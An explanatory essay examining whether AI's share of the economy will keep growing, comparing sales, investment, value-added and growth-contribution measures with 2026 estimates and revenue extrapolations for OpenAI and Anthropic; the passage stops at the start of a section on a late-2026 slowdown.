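# Will AI's Share of the Economy Keep Growing? The Case for Extending the Trends of the 2020s, and Its Limits

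## The claim, and the different ways to measure AI's share of the economy

Artificial intelligence became a large commercial industry in the 2020s. Most of the recent growth comes from generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request. Its best-known products are language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers sell access by subscription or by the amount of text a model processes. The models run in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips.

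Economists usually express the size of an industry as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. "Final" leaves out whatever other producers use up along the way, such as the flour a bakery buys. On this scale AI is still small. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put generative AI sales at around one-thousandth of the world economy. But those sales have been growing several-fold a year, which suggests an argument about the future:

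1. AI's economic footprint, meaning its size in the economy by some stated measure, has grown much faster than GDP.
2. The causes of that growth are still at work.
3. Nothing is likely to reverse the growth soon.
4. So AI's share of the economy is smaller this year than it will ever be again.

Past growth is the easiest part to check. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, by You and Bye's count. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, reports in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of that year and 4.3 percent in the third. The BEA's rates are adjusted for inflation and the revenue figures are not, but a few points of inflation account for little of the difference.

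It is harder to tell from the record whether the causes will persist. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as when it triples each year from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27. A sigmoid, or S-curve, looks almost the same early on but then flattens at a ceiling, so several years of tripling fit either. You and Bye add that growth curves are often several S-curves stacked on one another. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after the launch of ChatGPT, then its growth slowed to a tripling in 2024, and they suggest that coding agents may have set off a later burst of growth.

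### A modest claim and a strong one

The conclusion can be read in two ways. The floor claim is that AI's share of the economy will never again be lower than it is this year. The steep-rise claim is that the share will multiply within a few years. People who find the floor claim obvious can come to accept the steep-rise claim without noticing that it is a much stronger claim.

A flattening curve does little harm to the floor claim. If AI sales triple and then stop growing for good, while GDP grows by 5 percent a year in money terms, AI's share takes about 22 years to fall from its peak to where it started. On a strict reading of "never", even that slow decline eventually breaks the claim, and the premises above only rule out a reversal "soon". The serious threat is a lasting fall, deep enough to undo all the growth since this year. That danger is greatest in the next year or two, before the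 share has had time to rise far above its current level.

You and Bye give a reason to think that sales are unlikely to see such a fall. They argue that even if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while through diffusion, the spread of existing tools to people and firms that do not yet use them.

The steep-rise claim depends on several more years of rapid growth. If sales triple every year, they grow tenfold in a little over two years. You and Bye calculate that at this pace, frontier AI revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and use it only to set out two possibilities, that growth slows within six years or that AI will have reshaped the economy by then. If growth instead dropped to 30 percent a year, the top of the range they give for mature technology giants, tenfold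 growth would take almost nine years. AI's share would still rise every year, which is enough for the floor claim but not for the steep-rise claim.

### Sales, and how they count a dollar twice

Both claims are incomplete without a defined numerator and denominator for AI's share. Five measures are in use: sales of AI services, investment in data centers and chips, the value added by an AI sector, AI's contribution to GDP growth, and the extra output of firms that use AI.

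News reports cite sales most often, usually as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this is well above what it took in over the past year. If monthly sales triple smoothly over a year, that year's revenue is about 60 percent of the final run rate. Companies also account for sales differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only the share it receives from the platform, as You and Bye point out. Sales figures leave out free use and the AI that a company such as Meta runs inside its own products.

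The choice of what to include matters even more. Published figures for AI revenue in 2025 ranged from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, a fortyfold spread that *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* breaks into steps. The top figure, from the research firm Gartner, covers almost all kinds of AI spending worldwide, including $389 billion for AI-enabled devices. IDC, a rival firm, leaves out consumer devices and arrives at $307 billion. A tally of 68 vendors, with resales between them removed, comes to about $123 billion. The $37 billion figure covers only generative AI for business customers in the United States.

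Removing resales makes such a difference because AI companies buy so much from one another. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, describe three overlapping groups: hardware vendors, cloud companies that own data centers and rent out computing, and the labs that develop models. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a cloud company buys chips for $60 million and rents computing to an AI developer for $100 million. The developer sells AI services to a bank for $150 million, and nobody buys anything else.

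| Seller | Buyer | Sales ($ million) | Inputs used up ($ million) | Value added ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Cloud company | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Cloud company | AI developer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AI developer | Bank | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | | 310 | 100 | 210 |

Total sales are $310 million, but the bank, the only customer outside the industry, paid $150 million. The developer paid $100 million of that to the cloud company in rent. If the cloud company then spent $60 million of the rent on chips, that $60 million is counted in the sales of all three firms.

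Value added avoids most of this. The BEA defines it as an industry's output (for most industries, its sales) minus its intermediate inputs (the goods and services it uses up in production). What remains goes to wages, profits and certain taxes, and the sum over all industries equals GDP. In the example, the developer's $100 million of rent drops out because it is an intermediate input. The chips stay in because they last for years, so buying them is capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets), which GDP counts as a final product. But if the chip maker is in Taiwan, its $60 million counts toward Taiwan's GDP, and the American total falls to $150 million.

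Actual AI spending passes through the same chain. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, the economist DeLong compares $30 billion of revenue from users with $100 billion of spending on the build-out. Out of that $100 billion, the chip designers paid $22 billion to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Adding the $22 billion to the $100 billion would count it twice.

### Investment and value added

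Capital expenditure is a convenient measure because listed companies report it every quarter. Carpinelli and colleagues count more than $275 billion at the large technology companies in the first three quarters of 2025, already above the $245 billion for all of 2024. Some of that money bought things unrelated to AI, and the companies seldom publish an exact breakdown. A larger problem is that capital expenditure doesn't measure use. A data center counts in full when a company builds it, whether its chips later run day and night or sit idle, so investment reflects what companies expect to sell.

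Value added is the natural measure for a share of GDP, since GDP is a sum of value added. But *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, by the BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), explains that the official tables have no product category for AI alone, though they distinguish three types of blade for powered circular saws. The paper proposes a satellite account, a side calculation that picks out the relevant products, estimates the AI part of each and works out what that part adds to GDP. The BEA has used this method to estimate that the digital economy made up 10.0 percent of GDP in 2022. An estimate for AI would depend on decisions about scope, such as whether building a data center counts as producing AI. The BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year.

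Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, make an unofficial estimate by imagining that every data center and AI lab sits on an island that imports its electricity and human labor. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports, and they put this "AI GDP" at about $250 billion for the United States in 2025, close to the revenue of the country's scheduled passenger airlines. Unlike the BEA's definition, theirs subtracts wages, which ordinary value added includes. The figure includes free use because they infer output from the computing that AI consumes. It relies on rough assumptions, including an even split of computing between developing models and running trained models for users (inference). Like any measure of the AI sector alone, it excludes whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay.

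### Growth contributions, and gains among AI's users

AI's contribution to GDP growth is the number of percentage points of a period's growth that come from AI-related spending or production. Estimates vary widely. Goldman Sachs analysts described AI's effect on the US economy in 2025 as "basically zero", the technology news site TechSpot reported, while Fortune (2026) attributed more than three-quarters of US growth in early 2026 to AI-related spending. These estimates cover different periods, but the method alone can change the result substantially. Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 after subtracting imported equipment. Over the first nine months of that year, investment net of imports supplied about 20 percent of growth. Measured by value added in technology industries,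 the share was about 40 percent for the first half. Both calculations cover technology broadly, so neither isolates AI.

A growth contribution also doesn't measure size. If AI investment rises from $400 billion to $600 billion in a $30 trillion economy, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth, before subtracting imports. If investment then stays at $600 billion the next year, it adds nothing to that year's growth.

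A consumer's ChatGPT subscription counts directly in GDP as consumption, but the bank's $150 million does not, because it pays for an input to the bank's services. If the bank saves $150 million in wages and sells the same services at the same prices, its value added falls by the amount that the cloud company and the developer gain. The AI sector's share of GDP rises, even though GDP is unchanged apart from the chips.

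The bank's use of AI raises GDP only if the bank produces more, or if the people and money it frees produce something elsewhere. The extra output of AI-using firms is meant to capture these gains, which could eventually be much larger than the AI industry's own income. They are also the hardest to observe, because nobody sees what the bank would have produced without AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares industries that use AI heavily with the rest, before and after 2021. In its main model, AI use is associated with higher productivity. The results are weaker under different assumptions about when AI became widespread, and the comparison has only two years of data after 2021. AI that firms get free or bundled with other products does not appear as an input. Its effects are counted in total factor productivity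 (output per combined unit of labor and capital), along with everything else the statistics don't measure.

Productivity in the US information sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector includes software publishing and data processing, so it contains makers of AI as well as users. Its productivity is therefore a poor guide to what banks or hospitals gain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the productivity effects across the whole economy are small so far, even as investment and AI revenue climb sharply.

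### Why a share can fall while use rises

A share of GDP is a share of spending, which is price times quantity. If a bank uses ten times as much AI while the price of each task falls by 95 percent, its AI bill halves. Something similar happened to farming, which made up most of the economy in the early nineteenth century. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* recounts how machines took over nearly all the work and the relative price of farm goods collapsed. Korinek and McKelvey point to semiconductors, whose quality-adjusted output grew enormously for decades while their share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable.

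So far AI has escaped this pattern. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of inference at a given level of quality fell by about 94 percent a year, but their measure of AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in money terms in both 2024 and 2025 because use grew faster than prices fell. Prices may not keep falling at that rate. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is becoming a binding constraint as models grow.

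The five measures can also move in different directions. If competition forces AI developers to cut prices, their sales may shrink while the bank's output grows. If cloud companies finish a wave of construction, investment drops while the new data centers keep earning rent. In that case the floor claim would hold for sales and fail for investment in the same year. The claim is most likely to fail for investment, because companies can cut next year's construction as soon as they expect less demand, long before existing customers stop paying.

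## How large AI was in the economy in 2026

AI made up about 1 percent of the US economy in 2026, or somewhat less, by the measures that compare like with like. Sales give the smallest figure. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion in August, which would be a third of 1 percent of US GDP even if all their customers were American. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) cites bank data in which only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI, typically $20 to $30 a month.

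Investment is larger and easier to misread, because published estimates for 2026 run from 0.8 to 2.4 percent of GDP.

### Investment in data centers and chips

The lower figure comes from Epoch AI. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) estimates that AI-related data center construction, computing hardware and networking equipment came to about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $250 billion at an annual rate. Computing infrastructure of all kinds reached 1.5 percent, up from an average of 0.7 percent between 2015 and 2022.

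Epoch AI builds the estimate from three parts. For computers, it takes the BEA's figures for business spending on computers and related equipment, extends the 2015–2022 trend in that spending as a share of GDP, and attributes all spending above the trend to AI. The construction figure comes from a Census Bureau survey. For networking equipment, Epoch AI infers the size of most of the world market from one supplier's revenue and market share, then assumes that 70 percent of it is in the United States.

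The trend step overstates AI spending if companies bought more ordinary office computers than the trend predicts, and understates it if they cut back on office computers to pay for AI. Still, the growth in computer spending since mid-2023 closely tracks both US net imports of AI chips and Nvidia's revenue from American customers, which suggests that the method mostly captures AI spending.

The higher figure comes from Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, who add up the capital expenditure of five companies:

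| Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Total as % of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | – |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4 |

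The figures up to 2025 come from company accounts. The 2026 figures are the companies' own forecasts, except Microsoft's, which analysts pieced together from its statements. The 2027 figures are much less certain because none of the five companies had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter base them on signs of future spending, such as Microsoft's data center leases that have not yet begun, which grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

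The 2.4 percent is three times Epoch AI's figure mainly because Wachter and Wachter, as they acknowledge, divide worldwide spending by U.S. GDP. A data center that Microsoft builds in Europe adds to their total, though it is not investment in the United States. The 2.4 percent also covers all of 2026, while Epoch AI's 0.8 percent covers only the first three months of a year in which spending was rising fast.

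Rough arithmetic can close most of the gap. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, puts the capital spending of the five big cloud companies in the first quarter of 2026 at about $150 billion, or 2 percent of US GDP. If 70 percent of that was spent in the United States, the figure falls to 1.4 percent. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), reports that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. In 2022, before the boom, the five companies were already spending 0.6 percent of GDP. Subtracting the US share of that, again assumed to be 70 percent, leaves about 1 percent, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate given how rough both methods are.

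The company totals also omit some AI investment. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four smaller data center owners spent about another $38 billion in 2025. The large companies are also leasing more data centers instead of building them, so Soto and colleagues warn that capital expenditure could increasingly understate the build-out.

Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to AI's share of the US economy. The company totals are more useful for judging the pace of growth, because they go back several years and were calculated in nearly the same way throughout. The five companies' spending will have more than tripled in two years if the 2026 forecasts are right, and so will its ratio to GDP. Investment has therefore already gone through one increase of the kind described in the steep-rise claim.

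Whether this is large by historical standards also depends on which spending is counted as AI investment. Wachter and Wachter compare their ratio with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP, and conclude that AI passes that peak by a wide margin in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 0.8 percent is about half that peak. Goldman Sachs argues that even if companies spend much more in 2027 than analysts expect, AI investment as a share of GDP would stay within the range of earlier technology cycles. The bank estimates worldwide AI investment at $1.1 trillion in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027*, 2026), which is around 1 percent of world output.

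### AI as a single sector

In a working paper for the Bank of Canada, Korinek and McKelvey estimate what the AI sector produces from the electricity that American data centers use for AI. They use the power consumption of each type of chip to work out how many hours the chips ran, then value those hours at market rental rates. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. They assign half of it, $110 billion, to developing models and the other half to running models for users. They multiply the second half by 1.5 to account for what AI companies charge above their computing costs, which gives $164 billion of AI services. Adding the two amounts and subtracting about $23 billion for electricity and labor gives their "AI GDP" of $250.7 billion.

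That was about 0.8 percent of US GDP in 2025, up from 0.35 percent in 2024. Epoch AI's figure is also 0.8 percent, but this is a coincidence, because it counts new buildings and machines while Korinek and McKelvey count what the machines produce. They split computing evenly between development and use based on anecdotal evidence, but the total is not very sensitive to the split. If 70 percent of computing had gone to users, the same method would give about $270 billion.

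These figures are in current prices. Korinek and McKelvey also estimate how much the quantity of AI output grew, counting better output as more output. At a fixed level of performance, the price per token (a fragment of text, the unit in which developers charge) fell by about 97 percent a year. But answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of an answer fell by 94 percent a year. They find that quality-adjusted AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent a year in both 2024 and 2025, or about 27-fold each year.

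These two results seem to clash with the growth in money terms. If quantity multiplies by 27 while the price falls to 6 percent of its former level, spending should multiply by 27 × 0.06 = 1.6, a rise of 60 percent. Yet in money terms AI GDP grew by 145 percent, a factor of more than 2.4. The explanation is that the 94 percent applies only to running models. The cost of developing a model of a given quality fell more slowly. Better algorithms cut the computing required by about two-thirds a year, and computing itself became cheaper, for a total fall of about 73 percent. The factors implied by the paper's 2025 figures then fit together:

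| 2025 compared with 2024 | Quantity multiplied by | Price multiplied by | Spending multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models for users | 38.5 | 0.063 | 2.4 |
| Developing models | 8.9 | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| AI GDP as a whole | 27.6 | 0.089 | 2.4 |

So the price of AI output as a whole fell by about 91 percent, and 27 × 0.09 gives the right answer.

Quality-adjusted growth doesn't measure AI's share of the economy. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about as much as the entire US economy, but nobody in 2023 would have bought anything like that amount of AI output. The adjustment also assumes that higher benchmark scores are worth proportionally more to users. Korinek and McKelvey say this link is uncertain, and people often use a powerful model for a task that a weak one could do. As an upper bound, if all the quality gains had passed into final products, they would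 have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025.

### How much of US growth came from AI

Estimates of AI's share of American economic growth in early 2026 range from a third to three-quarters. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate a much smaller contribution, almost nothing for 2025 and a few tenths of a percentage point for 2026. Most of this disagreement comes from what each estimate counts as AI and whether it subtracts imports.

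The highest estimates of AI's share of growth divide all technology investment by total growth. In the first quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.0 percent, according to the first official estimate. JBizNews' *AI Drove Two-Thirds Of Q1 2026 GDP Growth* reports that investment in software and information technology equipment contributed 1.34 percentage points, or 67 percent of the total. The economics blog MishTalk puts the contribution of AI-related spending at 1.52 points, or 76 percent. That is more than all software and IT equipment contributed before subtracting imports, so it is very unlikely to be net of imports.

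Much of the AI build-out consists of machines made abroad, which add nothing to US GDP. The Federal Reserve economist Michael Waugh found that imports of AI-related products had grown by 73 percent since 2023, and all other imports by only 3 percent (reported in Fortune 2026).

Soto and colleagues add up software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their result for the first quarter of 2026 as 0.73 percentage points, or 35 percent of growth, which the BEA had by then revised to 2.1 percent. Without the 0.45-point subtraction for net imports, the share would be 56 percent. Imports therefore account for about half of the gap between 35 percent and MishTalk's 76 percent, and the choice of categories accounts for most of the rest.

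Using one set of data, Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, starts with the broadest definition of technology investment, which includes medical instruments and photocopiers. Excluding those lowers technology's share of growth somewhat, and subtracting imports lowers it further. Some of what remains is ordinary technology spending, so Knightley puts AI's share at about a third.

| Estimate | Period | What counts as AI | Subtracts imports? | Share of US growth |
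|---|---|---|---|---|
| MishTalk | First quarter of 2026 | "AI-related spending" | No | 76% |
| JBizNews | First quarter of 2026 | All software and IT equipment | No | 67% |
| Knightley, broadest | Year to second quarter of 2026 | All information-processing equipment, software, data centers | No | 50% |
| Knightley, narrower | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | No | 44% |
| Knightley, net | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | Yes | 36% |
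| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centers, power facilities | Yes | 35% |

Software probably explains much of the remaining gap between these estimates and Goldman Sachs's. Soto and colleagues count all software investment, and Knightley assumes that AI accounts for most of its growth. American firms write much of their software in the United States, so subtracting imported hardware hardly affects it. An estimate that counts only AI consists mostly of chips and servers, which are largely imported. This is why Goldman's chief economist said AI boosted the US economy by "basically zero" in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025* attributes this estimate to how much of the money goes overseas.

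Figures for a single quarter can also understate AI's contribution to growth. In the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TD Securities analysts cited in TMGM's *US GDP*, AI investment added 0.7 percentage points to growth while AI-related imports subtracted 1.3, for a net reduction of about 0.6 points. Buying foreign equipment doesn't by itself reduce GDP, but a chip may enter the country months before it goes into a data center. Until then it counts as inventory, which a tally of AI investment leaves out. This difference in timing matters less over longer periods. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI spending supplied about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth over the four quarters of 2025.

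Percentages of growth are also unstable because the denominator is small and the BEA keeps revising it. TD Securities used a growth figure of 1.4 percent for that quarter. By November 2026 the official figure had been revised down to 0.2 percent, according to a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The same 0.7 points of AI investment went from half of all growth to three and a half times all growth. MishTalk divides the same 1.52 points by different official totals and gets shares from 54 to 95 percent. The contribution is better stated in percentage points. For early 2026, a reasonable estimate is a few tenths of a point for AI alone and about 0.7 points for the wider technology categories.

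This kind of accounting can't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI, because some of the workers and money would have gone elsewhere. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) argues that AI is pulling real resources away from other investment, noting that construction of business structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. Goldman's economists Rindels and Mericle agree that data centers draw builders away, because their profit margins are more than twice as high as those on non-tech projects. But in Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026), they find only a small effect through credit. AI borrowing has raised other companies' interest costs by 0.05 percentage points, which may have reduced other investment by $10 billion. They think that people exaggerate both AI's contribution to growth and its harm to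 the rest of the economy.

AI also affects the economy through the stock market, an effect the investment figures don't include. Knightley estimates that households spend an extra $144 billion a year, about 0.4 percent of GDP, because their financial assets have gained value since the launch of ChatGPT. This attributes the whole $33 trillion gain to AI, which surely overstates AI's effect, since stocks rise for other reasons too.

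The third quarter of 2026 followed the same pattern as the first. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports a first estimate that investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in computers and related equipment and 9.6 percent in software. Brown attributes part of the later upward revision of economic growth, from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, to the AI build-out and software. Many of the machines were again imported, so Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes AI's contribution as big before subtracting imports and more modest afterward.

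### How the boost can fade while spending rises

The formula that Soto and colleagues use comes down, apart from a small correction for compounding, to a simple product:

contribution to growth ≈ spending as a share of GDP in the previous period × growth rate of spending

For the five companies' totals, this gives 0.8 percent × 69 percent, or about 0.5 points, in 2025. In 2026 it gives 1.2 percent × 98 percent, or 1.2 points. Spending rises by $335 billion in 2027, less than the $374 billion increase in 2026, and the contribution slips to 2.4 percent × 44 percent, or about 1.1 points. These numbers overstate the real effect because they use worldwide spending and ignore imports and inflation, but correcting for this would not change the pattern.

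If spending then grows by 10 percent in 2028, to about $1.2 trillion, it would add only 0.3 points to growth, less than a third of the boost in 2027. Its ratio to GDP would still rise from 3.4 to 3.6 percent if GDP grows by 3 percent in money terms. Reports that AI had stopped driving growth could therefore be accurate even when AI spending was at a record share of GDP, and they would not be evidence against the floor claim. But a larger share also means that a cut in spending reduces growth more. Cutting spending by 20 percent from a level of 3.4 percent of GDP would take about 0.7 points off growth before allowing for imports, compared with 0.1 points for the same cut in 2022.

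Goldman Sachs forecasts that global AI investment will rise from $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion in 2027, but that the yearly change as a share of GDP will be largest in the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes. After that, the boost to growth shrinks unless spending accelerates again. The bank also expects AI to remain the main force behind US business investment in 2027, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026).

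### Adoption, prices, jobs and productivity

The extra output of firms that use AI is the only measure without a usable figure for 2026. Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues reviewed the evidence through about June and found that AI had clear effects on investment and some prices, but little detectable effect on total employment or productivity.

Studies find that AI adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey to estimate that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. The share of workers whose employers use AI is probably higher, because bigger firms tend to have higher adoption rates. The adoption rate doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026),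 based on a survey of executives at US firms, describes adoption as already widespread but shallow.

AI's effect on prices is easier to see. Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and other goods that data centers need have become more expensive. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because developers have added AI features. Together, these increases raised the overall inflation rate. Baker reports that after their review, in the third quarter of 2026, prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent. These prices had fallen for decades before the AI boom. Part of the recent growth in AI's share of investment therefore reflects higher equipment prices rather than more computing.

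The evidence on jobs that Carollo and colleagues review is mixed, and the effects are small. AI seems to have affected early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Soto and colleagues add that early research finds slower hiring of young workers, not more layoffs. Employers' announcements make the effect look much larger. Knightley cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which companies gave AI as the reason for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24 percent of the total. But the firm cautions that blaming AI can win over investors, so these announcements are weak evidence of what caused the cuts.

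US productivity growth has picked up in recent years. Carollo and colleagues think this mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, although they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. Soto and colleagues sort industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information and finance, but it was already growing faster there before generative AI spread. If AI were responsible, the gap between the groups should have widened, and so far it has not clearly done so. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues report productivity gains from AI, but the gains the researchers could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived.

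## What happens if AI revenue keeps growing at recent rates

If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic triples every year, it will reach 1 percent of world GDP in late 2028 and 10 percent around the end of 2030. If the growth rate halves every year instead, their revenue may never reach 1 percent. The record covers less than three years, and growth slowed in the second half of 2026, so the data don't yet rule out either path.

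You and Bye track the two companies' combined run-rate revenue:

| Date | Combined run rate ($ billion) | Growth since the previous date, as a yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | – |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.7 |
| August 2026 | 105 | 7.5 |

The last multiple is annualized. Revenue grew 3.5-fold in less than eight months, which would be about 7.5-fold over a full year.

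You and Bye add the two companies' revenues together because Anthropic was catching up with a larger rival, and a company can grow quickly by taking a competitor's customers even if the market isn't growing. Even in the combined total, most of the acceleration in 2026 came from Anthropic, whose run rate rose from $9 billion to $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's roughly doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion, a pace of about threefold a year, which was similar to its earlier growth. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) measured 3.2-fold annual growth from the end of 2023 to August 2025.

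You and Bye initially expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, from tripling to doubling, then to 50 percent a year and eventually to 20 or 30 percent. Instead, it sped up two years in a row. They offer two interpretations. The burst of growth from coding agents, which began around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, may subside once programmers have adopted them. Or AI may be "defying gravity", and each year without a slowdown is further evidence that it will automate much of the economy. They think the answer depends partly on whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or the market for advanced AI as a whole becomes saturated.

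They leave the question open and treat each new quarter of revenue as a test, but they argue that one more year of fast growth would resolve much of it. If combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, they expect AI to eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, even if models stop improving then. This is a judgment about adoption, because revenue would have to more than triple again without better models.

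### Working through the extrapolation

World GDP is roughly $110 trillion, the figure used in Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*. One percent of that is $1.1 trillion, or 10.5 times the $105 billion of August 2026. At a constant growth rate, the time to reach a target is:

years = log(target ÷ starting revenue) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If revenue triples each year, this gives log(10.5) ÷ log(3), or 2.1 years. The table gives the results for other growth rates, first with world GDP fixed at $110 trillion and then with GDP growing by 5 percent a year in money terms.

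| Revenue growth | Years to 1%, GDP fixed | Years to 10%, GDP fixed | Years to 1%, GDP growing | Years to 10%, GDP growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Doubles every year | 3.4 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 200% in the first year, then the rate falls by a quarter each year | 2.4 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| 200% in the first year, then the rate halves each year | 3.7 | never | never | never |

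If revenue doubles each year instead of tripling, it reaches the 1 percent mark a little over a year later and the 10 percent mark two and a half to three years later. A declining growth rate, shown in the third row, delays the 1 percent mark by only a few months compared with constant tripling, but delays the 10 percent mark by three to six years.

In the last row, revenue growth halves each year, from 200 percent to 100, 50, 25 and so on, which at first is much like the slowdown You and Bye had expected. Revenue levels off at about $1.5 trillion. If GDP keeps growing, AI's share peaks at 0.96 percent after six years and then declines, taking more than 40 years to fall back to where it started. The peak is still ten times the share in August 2026, so even this path satisfies the steep-rise claim for sales. If growth instead settled at 25 percent after the third year, revenue would reach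 10 percent of GDP after 14 years with GDP fixed, or 18 with GDP growing.

In the same article, Epoch AI estimates that tasks people can do remotely account for around 20 percent of world GDP, or $22 trillion. If AI made that work 10 percent more productive and developers captured 10 percent of the gain, they would earn $220 billion a year. Epoch AI calls these inputs speculative, but they help show what reaching the revenue targets would require. Reaching $1.1 trillion would take, for example, a 25 percent gain in productivity with developers capturing 20 percent of it. Reaching $11 trillion would mean that developers earned half the value of all remote-capable work, or that AI also did a large amount of physical work. A very successful software industry could reach the lower target, but the higher one would need AI to replace a large part of human labor.

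An error of 25 percent in the starting figure moves the 1 percent mark by only two to four months, so uncertainty about OpenAI's revenue has little effect on the dates. In September 2026 several outlets put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion, and in October the reported figure dropped to $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure came from an attempt to count sales through cloud partners the way Anthropic does. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or its investors produced it.

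The $40 billion in the August total has a similar flaw. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) reports that it included sales to Microsoft's cloud customers that had stopped bringing OpenAI any revenue around April. But *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, an annual rate of $40 billion for a period centered on mid-August, so the overstatement was probably small.

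Anthropic's figure would also shrink under OpenAI's method, which leaves out the cloud partners' cut, but only by about 8 percent. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic pays these partners about 16 percent of each dollar it earns through them, and that such sales made up half its revenue in 2025. Mixing the two methods would distort growth rates more. Comparing OpenAI's $40 billion in August with the $70 billion reported in September would suggest growth of 75 percent in six weeks, most of it due to the difference in accounting.

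### The slowdown in the second half of 2026

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its prospectus gave the first official figures for its revenue. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and remarks to investors.

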